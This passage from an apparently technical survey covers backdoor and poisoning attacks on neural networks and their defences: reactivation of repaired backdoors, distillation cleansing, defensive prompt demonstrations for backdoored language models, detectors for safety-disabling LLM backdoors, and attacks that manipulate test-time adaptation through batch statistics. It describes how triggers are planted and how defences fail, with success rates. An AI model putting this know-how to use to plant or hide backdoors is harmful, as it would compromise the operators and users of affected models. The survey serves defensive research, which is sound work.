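An attacker trying to resist the pruning stage would want the backdoor to share neurons with normal predictions, because those neurons would rank high for accuracy and TTBD would spare them. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes a case of this kind in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. Its "clean-label" attack adds triggers to training examples but leaves their labels correct. Pruning the least active neurons until accuracy had dropped four points did not reliably weaken the backdoor, because the trigger relied on neurons that also contributed to normal predictions.

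That experiment chose neurons by their activity on clean data, as Fine-Pruning does, so TTBD might do better. TTBD lowered the attack success rate of one clean-label backdoor, a pattern of faint stripes, from 91.47% to 2.77%. Neurons are probably shared to varying degrees, and an attacker could train a model to share more of them.

A low attack success rate after repair doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) finds that the original backdoor can remain in a repaired model and that an attacker can reactivate it by adding a perturbation to the trigger. The attacker can compute this perturbation from the repaired model's parameters, by querying the repaired model, or by repairing a copy of the backdoored model in the same way. The last option suits an attacker who supplied the model and knows how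 TTBD works. The attacker can also send inputs meant to mislead the repair, a danger common to methods that learn from test data.

Other ways of using triggered inputs may be more thorough than pruning. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), the defender strengthens the backdoor in a copy of the model by fine-tuning it on a small set of triggered examples. The resulting change in the parameters gives the backdoor's direction, and the defender subtracts that change from the original model. DDP could perhaps supply the examples, although any clean images among them would distort the result. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) looks for directions in the network's internal representations instead, and uses them to counter the backdoor as the model runs, without any training.

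### Distillation from clean unlabelled images

*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) takes the opposite approach and uses unlabelled images that contain no triggers. It uses knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network is trained to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher", here the backdoored model. Because the trigger never appears, the teacher's outputs don't show the backdoor behaviour, so the student isn't trained to reproduce it.

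The student starts as a copy of the teacher with some of its weights replaced by random ones. The share of random weights rises from 1% in the earliest layers to 27% in the last blocks, because early layers hold basic visual features that are hard to relearn. The defender then trains the student to minimise

KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student), with p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where z_k is the logit for class k and T is a temperature that controls how evenly the probability is spread. No labels appear in this loss.

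The table gives averages for six backdoors on CIFAR-10. The student worked best with images from the same source as the training data, but other photographs helped too.

| Unlabelled images for distillation | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 92.74% | 97.18% |
| 2,500 from CIFAR-10 | 91.59% | 3.74% |
| 2,500 from TinyImageNet | 91.06% | 15.32% |
| 2,500 traffic signs | 82.59% | 17.99% |
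| 20,000 varied images from ImageNet | 91.99% | 9.71% |

The averages for unrelated images hide some failures. Attack success was still 61.75% for a faint noise trigger after distillation on TinyImageNet, and 83.89% for image warping after distillation on traffic signs. Adding more TinyImageNet images worsened the result for three faint triggers. Pang and colleagues suggest that some internet photographs contain slight noise that resembles these triggers.

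Pang's method loses only about one point of clean accuracy with CIFAR-10 images, but it needs a full training run and 25 times as many images as TTBD. It also can't safely use the inputs a deployed model receives if an attacker may be among the users, because the teacher would give triggered images the attacker's label and pass the backdoor on to the student. Filtering the inputs with a detector first might not be enough, since Guan and colleagues warn that even a very small share of missed triggers can preserve a backdoor during fine-tuning. Ma (2025) showed in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* that manipulated images can give the student a backdoor even when the teacher has none.

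Clean images may not be enough either. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) is about backdoors that persist when someone reuses a model, even with clean data.

### Demonstrations for language models that nobody can alter

A company that builds a product on someone else's language model often has access only through a web service, so it cannot prune the model or distil a new one from its weights. In *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023) put correctly labelled examples of the task into the prompt before the user's text, hoping that these will influence the answer more than the trigger does. The method relies on in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from such examples without any change to its parameters.

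Suppose a backdoored model labels any film review containing the meaningless word "cf" as positive. The defender places five positive and five negative reviews, all correctly labelled, before the new review. In the most effective version, each example also includes an explanation of its label, which the defender generates in advance with another language model. The defender doesn't change the user's text, so the trigger remains in it.

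Mo and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, an open language model from Meta, with four kinds of trigger: rare words, a fixed sentence, a Biblical writing style and an unusual sentence structure. They compared it with back-translation, which translates the text into Chinese and back to disrupt the trigger. The table gives clean accuracy, then attack success, averaged here over the four triggers.

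| Task | No defence | Back-translation | Demonstrations with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 96.5% / 91.8% | 93.7% / 36.0% | 97.0% / 32.8% |
| Emotions in tweets, 4 classes | 82.2% / 59.3% | 80.4% / 33.3% | 76.1% / 14.7% |
| Types of question, 6 classes | 96.9% / 87.9% | 96.5% / 38.4% | 89.3% / 3.1% |

The demonstrations almost eliminated the attack on question types but lowered clean accuracy by more than seven points. On film reviews they were only slightly better than back-translation, and the fixed-sentence attack still succeeded 52.9% of the time. The backdoor remains in the model, and the longer prompt makes every query slower and more expensive.

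The defender also needs correctly labelled examples and has to know which task the user wants done, which is hard for a general chatbot. Mo and colleagues tried examples from 28 other tasks, and these sometimes worked better than examples from the right task. They also had a newer model, Llama 3 8B, review its own first answer. This requires no examples, and on film reviews it lowered attack success from at least 95% to between 1% and 38%, depending on the trigger, with almost no loss of accuracy.

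Attackers can also target the pool itself. Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ICLShield* that a few poisoned demonstrations can create a backdoor in a model that had none. Their defence favours examples that are likely to be clean, judging by the model's confidence and by similarity.

Detection is an alternative to correction when a wrong answer would have serious consequences. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) describes UniGuardian, which removes parts of a prompt and checks whether the output changes sharply, as it tends to when the missing part was a trigger. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) introduces BEAT, which targets backdoors that switch off a model's safety training. The defender joins a fixed test prompt to the user's input and examines only the first few tokens of the reply, about ten in the experiments, so the check takes less computation than generating a full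 answer.

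## Attacks that act through test-time adaptation

Tent, DAD and TTBD all learn from their inputs, so anyone who can send inputs can influence later predictions. The attackers who defeated Dent wanted the model to misclassify their own altered images. An attacker can also change the predictions for other people's images without altering those images. This is impossible with a static model, which handles every image independently.

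An attacker's images can affect every prediction in the same batch through the batch statistics, and predictions in later batches through the parameter updates.

### Changing predictions through the batch statistics

Suppose an activation has the value 1 on nine honest images, and an attacker adds a tenth image on which the value is 11. The mean rises from 1 to 2 and the variance from 0 to 9, so batch normalisation turns each honest activation into (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33, instead of 0. One such shift may not matter, but an attacker can choose images that shift many activations in many layers, and the combined shifts can change the predicted label of a particular honest image.

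Wu, Jia and colleagues first demonstrated this in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. Their attacker knows the model's current parameters and can see the other images in the batch but not alter them, as a malicious insider might. The attacker doesn't need to know which adaptation method the operator uses, because the attack targets only the statistics.

Each trial used an honest image and a wrong label, both picked at random, and counted as a success if the model gave the image that label. The images had corruptions of medium severity and came in batches of 200. The table gives the success rates.

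| Dataset | Malicious images per batch | New statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 (5%) | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20 (10%) | 55.5% | 45.7% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 (20%) | 92.8% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 (5%) | 46.8% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20 (10%) | 93.7% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 (20%) | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 (2.5%) | 80.8% | 75.7% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 (5%) | 99.5% | 98.7% |
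| ImageNet-C | 20 (10%) | 100% | 100% |

Tent's entropy step changes the model in a way the attack does not account for, but this lowers the success rate only slightly in most tested settings. Networks with more batch-normalisation layers seem more vulnerable. On CIFAR-10-C with 40 malicious images, the attack succeeded 92.8% of the time on a network with 28 such layers and 79.1% on one with 16.

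An attacker can also try to make the model misclassify every benign image in the batch. When adaptation updated only the batch-normalization statistics, the error rate on benign images rose from 10.7% to 28.0% on CIFAR-10-C with 20% malicious images, and from 47.8% to 79.0% on ImageNet-C with 10%. A stealthier version of the targeted attack on CIFAR-10-C still succeeded more than 75% of the time while lowering accuracy on the other benign images by only about two percentage points.

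The malicious images in these tests could look like anything. When Wu and colleagues limited each one to changes of at most 8/255 from an ordinary image, the attack's success rate on ImageNet-C was still close to 100%, but this required 32 malicious images per batch.

### Blended statistics and the median

Wu and colleagues found that starting from an adversarially trained network helped when a batch contained few malicious images. With 32 malicious images in a batch of 200, the attack on ImageNet-C still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

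They also blended the statistics of the test batch with those stored from training, which the attacker can't change:

mean used = τ · (training mean) + (1 − τ) · (batch mean)

The variance works the same way. If the stored mean in the ten-image example is 1 and τ is 0.6, the blended mean is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, so the attacker's shift shrinks from 1 to 0.4. An attacker with no limit on the activation can bring the blended mean back to 2 by raising the activation from 11 to 26.

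Blending also reduces adaptation to natural changes. In the earlier fog example, the mean moved from 2 to 5. The blended mean would be 3.2, which corrects only 40% of that shift.

On ImageNet-C, accuracy under natural corruption began to fall only when τ exceeded 0.6. Using only the training statistics in the last few layers lowered accuracy by up to about two points. Together, the two measures cut the success rate of an attack with 20 malicious images from 100% to roughly 50%. These tests used corruption of medium severity. The measures would probably lower accuracy more under severe corruption, because the training statistics fit those images less well.

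*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the mean with the median. In the ten-image example, the median stays at 1 however large the attacker's activation is. Fog affects every image, so it moves both the median and the mean to 5. The median therefore changes when most of the batch shifts, but changes little when only a few images do.

Park and colleagues proved that a single malicious value can move the mean by any amount, while the median stays within the range of the honest values if most values are honest. Malicious values can still move the median within that range. If 40 of 200 images push an activation above every honest value, the median becomes roughly the 63rd percentile of the honest values. With 80 such images, it becomes roughly the 83rd.

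The next table compares the remedies under a targeted attack on images with the most severe corruption. The attacker controlled 20% of each batch on the two CIFAR datasets and 10% on ImageNet-C. The moving average starts from the training statistics and gives each new batch a weight of 20%.

| Statistics used | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch mean | 83.9% | 91.8% | 97.8% |
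| Blend of training and batch | 33.9% | 16.6% | 32.2% |
| Moving average | 18.2% | 8.7% | 11.0% |
| Batch median | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Blend, using the median | 8.8% | 2.0% | 1.1% |

The median is clearly better than blending on all three datasets, although on CIFAR-10-C a simple moving average does as well as the median. Without an attack, using the median instead of the mean raised the error rate from 14.9% to 15.2% on CIFAR-10-C, from 40.1% to 40.8% on CIFAR-100-C and from 66.6% to 69.6% on ImageNet-C. The error probably rises because the network learned its weights with means, which differ from medians when activations are unevenly distributed.

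MedBN protects only the centre of the normalisation, because it still computes the variance by averaging squared distances from the median. Suppose that eight of nine honest activations are 1 and the ninth is 3. Without an attacker, MedBN normalises the ninth to 3.0. Adding a malicious activation of 11 reduces this output to 0.62, and adding one of 101 instead reduces it to 0.06, so the difference that the network needs almost disappears. Park and colleagues also tried a median-based measure of spread, which defended well but lowered accuracy too much.

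They also found that the filters and flatness objectives in methods such as EATA and SAR offer little protection, because malicious images tend to have low entropy and small gradients. When 20% of the images in a batch were malicious, at least 15% of the images that passed the filters were also malicious.

### Attackers with less access

These experiments assume an unusually powerful insider. Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that such assumptions exaggerate the danger. They compared the batch-statistics attack with TePA, an earlier poisoning attack, and proposed stricter limits on the attacker.

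| | Batch-statistics attack | TePA | Su's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knows about the model | Its current parameters | A substitute trained on similar data | Its original parameters only |
| Access to other people's images | Yes | No | No |
| When the malicious images arrive | During adaptation | All before adaptation starts | During adaptation |

They also count every query towards the attacker's budget and limit the attacker to part of the stream. The malicious images arrive in separate batches, so their statistics no longer affect the benign images directly. The malicious images can do harm only by changing what the model keeps from one batch to the next, such as the scales and shifts that Tent updates.

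Su and colleagues designed two attacks for these conditions. One makes the model uncertain among the wrong classes, which produces large entropy gradients. The other produces confident wrong predictions spread over many classes, so that filters for uncertain or repetitive predictions are less likely to exclude them. Both keep the malicious images' internal features close to those of ordinary images, so that what the model learns from the malicious images also affects how it handles ordinary images.

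The table gives error rates on benign images from CIFAR-10-C. CoTTA and ROID are adaptation methods that change the model more cautiously. CoTTA learns from a slowly changing average of the model's past parameters, and ROID keeps mixing the adapted model with the original.

| Method | No attack | Batch-statistics attack, adjusted | TePA, adjusted | Stronger of the two new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
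| Tent | 19.7% | 26.0% | 33.8% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 23.4% | 45.2% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 18.8% | 19.1% |

Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are more robust than researchers had thought. Their results support this for the older attacks and for the cautious methods, but not for Tent. Under the new attack, Tent did much worse than the static model, which does not adapt and had an error rate of 43.8%. On ImageNet-C, the same attack raised Tent's error rate from 63.5% to 78.0%, still below the static model's 82.1%.

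Other conditions also favoured the attacker. Half the stream was malicious, and the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the usual 8/255. When only 10% of the stream was malicious, the strongest attack raised the error rate from 20.7% to 39.2% for Tent, from 18.0% to 22.2% for EATA and from 19.0% to 19.9% for SAR.

Hiding the current parameters did little to protect Tent, because the attacker can keep a copy of the original model and update it using the answers to the malicious queries. The error rate was 73.9% when the attacker used this copy and 73.6% when the attacker knew the real parameters. Knowing the real parameters helped more against EATA, raising the error rate from 45.2% to 52.3%.

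Su and colleagues also added safeguards to plain entropy minimisation one at a time. An entropy filter lowered the error rate from 73.9% to 35.9% under the uncertainty attack, but only from 54.1% to 46.2% under the confident attack. Then requiring consistent predictions on altered copies of each image lowered the rates to 20.1% and 24.0%, respectively. Adding a slowly changing average of the model brought both to about 20%, close to Tent's error rate without an attack.

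Later work has extended this kind of poisoning to new settings, including federated systems, where each participant adapts a shared model to its own data (*FedPoisonTTP*, 2025).

### Triggers that need no backdoor

An attack that makes a model give one label unusually often is easy to notice, even without knowing the true labels. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, designed an attack that makes the model misclassify only images with a chosen trigger and leaves its other predictions nearly unchanged. The effect resembles a backdoor, but the original model is clean, so inspecting it before deployment would not reveal the attack.

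The attacker sends specially prepared images to a shared service. If another user's image in the same batch contains the trigger, the batch's shared statistics push the model's prediction for that image towards the attacker's label. The trigger could be a patch on a physical object that the other user photographs. The attacker needs the original model's parameters, but doesn't need to see other users' images or know the adaptation method.

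When the attacker controlled half of each batch and had a budget of 16/255, a faint striped trigger succeeded against Tent 89.6% of the time on CIFAR-10-C, 66.9% on CIFAR-100-C and 96.8% on ImageNet-C. Without the attacker's images in the batch, the same trigger produced the chosen label less than 3% of the time. EATA and SAR were at least as vulnerable as Tent on the CIFAR datasets, because the malicious images had lower entropy than benign ones and so passed the filters.

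Half a batch is a large share for one attacker to control. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack's average success rate was about 60% when the share varied randomly between 10% and 50%, and about 38% when the share was mostly near 10%.

Nguyen and Nguyen also tested some existing defences on CIFAR-10-C:

- **MedBN:** the attack still succeeded between 72% and 84% of the time, depending on the trigger and the adaptation method.
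- **CoTTA:** success fell to about 13%, but rose to about 41% when the attacker also blurred, cropped and flipped the malicious images.
- **Februus:** this purifier, which removes suspected triggers from the image, lowered the patch trigger's success against Tent from 79.3% to 51.5%.

They attribute the result for MedBN to gradient masking. A small change to any activation other than the median one does not change the median, so the gradient gives little guidance to an attacker who optimises directly against MedBN. They instead prepared their images against ordinary batch normalisation, and the effect carried over to MedBN. Croce and colleagues recommend transferred attacks for the same reason.

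This is consistent with the theorem behind MedBN, which assumes that honest values are the majority, because an attacker with half the batch is just outside that assumption. The test does not show how well transferred attacks would work against MedBN if the attacker controlled only 10% or 20% of the batch, as in Park and colleagues' experiments.

### Mixing harmful images and combining several views

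Filters discard images that might be useful. *PTTA* (Ma, Li and Xiang, 2025) instead looks for a benign image with the opposite effect on the adaptation objective and blends it with the harmful one. If one image would raise a parameter by 0.3 and another would lower it by 0.2, and the effects simply averaged, an equal blend would raise it by only 0.05. Real networks are not linear, so the effects would cancel less neatly.

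PTTA can be added to existing adaptation methods without careful tuning of a filter's threshold. Ma and colleagues report that it improves accuracy on several tasks, including adversarial defence. They call any sample that would undermine the optimisation "malicious", whether or not an attacker made it. An attacker would try to make an image pass as benign, and PTTA might then blend it into other images.

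*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) introduces SAFER, which replaces the prediction for a single view of an image with a combination of predictions for randomly altered copies. More reliable copies get more weight, much as in R-TPT. SAFER made several adaptation methods more robust to PGD attacks on varying shares of the stream, in tests on three collections of images in different styles and settings. Clean accuracy remained competitive.

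Su and colleagues' results also suggest that altered copies are among the more effective safeguards. But the attack that regained some of its effectiveness against CoTTA used altered copies too, so a stricter test of SAFER would let the attacker optimise over the random changes and weighting that SAFER uses.

### Planting a backdoor with unlabelled images

The attacks described so far work on a stream of inputs. An operator may instead collect a large set of unlabelled images and adapt the model to them over many passes before using it. Sheng, Liang and colleagues found in *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data* (2024) that someone who supplies those images can plant a lasting backdoor, even without access to the model.

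Test-time adaptation uses unlabelled images, so an attacker can't change the labels of triggered images as in an ordinary backdoor attack. Instead, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. The adaptation method labels these images itself, mostly correctly, and so learns to associate the trigger with that class. An attacker who doesn't know the true classes can use CLIP's predictions to choose the images.

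Sheng and colleagues tested SHOT and another adaptation method, NRC, on OfficeHome, a dataset of office and household objects in 65 classes that includes photographs, art and clip art. Triggered images made up about 2.5% of the data. With a faint Hello Kitty picture as the trigger, the attack success rate was 80.8% for SHOT and 86.9% for NRC. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points for both, so the operator would have little reason to suspect an attack.

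Their defence, DiffAdapt, gives less weight to classes that may contain triggered images:

1. The defender adapts the model as usual, which may plant a backdoor.
2. The defender adds random noise to each image and measures how much the adapted model's prediction changes. A triggered image has both its real content and the trigger pointing to the same class, so its prediction should change less.
3. The defender averages these changes over all images with the same predicted label, and adapts the original model again with the averages as weights.

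If the average change is 0.1 for images labelled "mug" and 0.4 for images labelled "chair", each "mug" image has a quarter of the influence of a "chair" image in the second round. Clean "mug" images also lose influence, because every image in a class gets the same weight.

The table gives results for SHOT with two triggers, the second of which is a perturbation computed to resemble the target class. Each pair of figures gives clean accuracy, then attack success.

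| Dataset | Trigger | Poisoned data, no defence | DiffAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Faint picture | 85.4% / 47.8% | 83.3% / 30.1% |
| Office | Perturbation | 85.0% / 81.6% | 82.7% / 15.4% |
| OfficeHome | Faint picture | 70.2% / 80.8% | 68.1% / 69.6% |
| OfficeHome | Perturbation | 70.7% / 75.8% | 67.8% / 2.6% |

DiffAdapt works well against the perturbation but poorly against the faint picture on OfficeHome, where Fine-Pruning lowered attack success further, to 63.3%. DiffAdapt lowers clean accuracy by two to three points and doubles the computation. None of the triggers was designed to evade it. An attacker who knew the method might look for a trigger whose effect is sensitive to noise.

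Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that backdoors are harder to plant during online adaptation such as Tent's, which changes the model much less.

### What a reset removes

These attacks leave their effects in different places, which determines how long the effects last. The table assumes the operator has kept a clean copy of the original model.

| Attack | When the batch ends | When the operator restores the original model |
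|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels through batch statistics | Ends if each batch has its own statistics | Ends |
| Trigger that relies on the attacker's images | Needs new malicious images in the next batch | Ends |
| Poisoned parameter updates | Continues | Ends |
| Backdoor planted during adaptation | Continues | Ends, but can return if the operator adapts to the same data |

A moving average reduces the effect of malicious statistics but makes it last longer. If an attacker shifts the mean of one batch by 1 and each new batch has a weight of 20%, the average moves by 0.2 and is still off by about 0.02 after ten clean batches. Nado and colleagues' option of keeping the first batch's statistics is riskier, because an attacker who gets into that batch would affect every later prediction until the operator replaces those statistics.

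Park and colleagues found that Tent's error rate on honest images from CIFAR-10-C was 28.1% when they attacked a single batch and 35.7% when they attacked every batch. Accumulated damage to the parameters can't explain all of this increase, because the error rate also rose, from 31.0% to 35.3%, with new statistics only, where nothing carries over between batches.

Partial resets also help. CoTTA resets each weight to its original value with a probability of 1% at every update, so after 69 updates about half the weights have been reset at least once. In Su and colleagues' tests, adding this measure alone to entropy minimisation lowered the error rate from 73.9% to 50.7% under the uncertainty attack, and from 54.1% to 29.7% under the confident attack.

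Resetting the whole model after every batch, as Dent does, would remove poisoned updates along with useful ones. An operator who resets only after noticing a problem may wait too long, because accuracy can't be measured without true labels. Checking for unusual changes in how often the model predicts each label may not reveal the attack. In Nguyen and Nguyen's attack on CIFAR-10-C, the distribution of predicted labels differed from normal by a KL divergence of only 0.006, compared with more than 0.03 for an earlier targeted attack.
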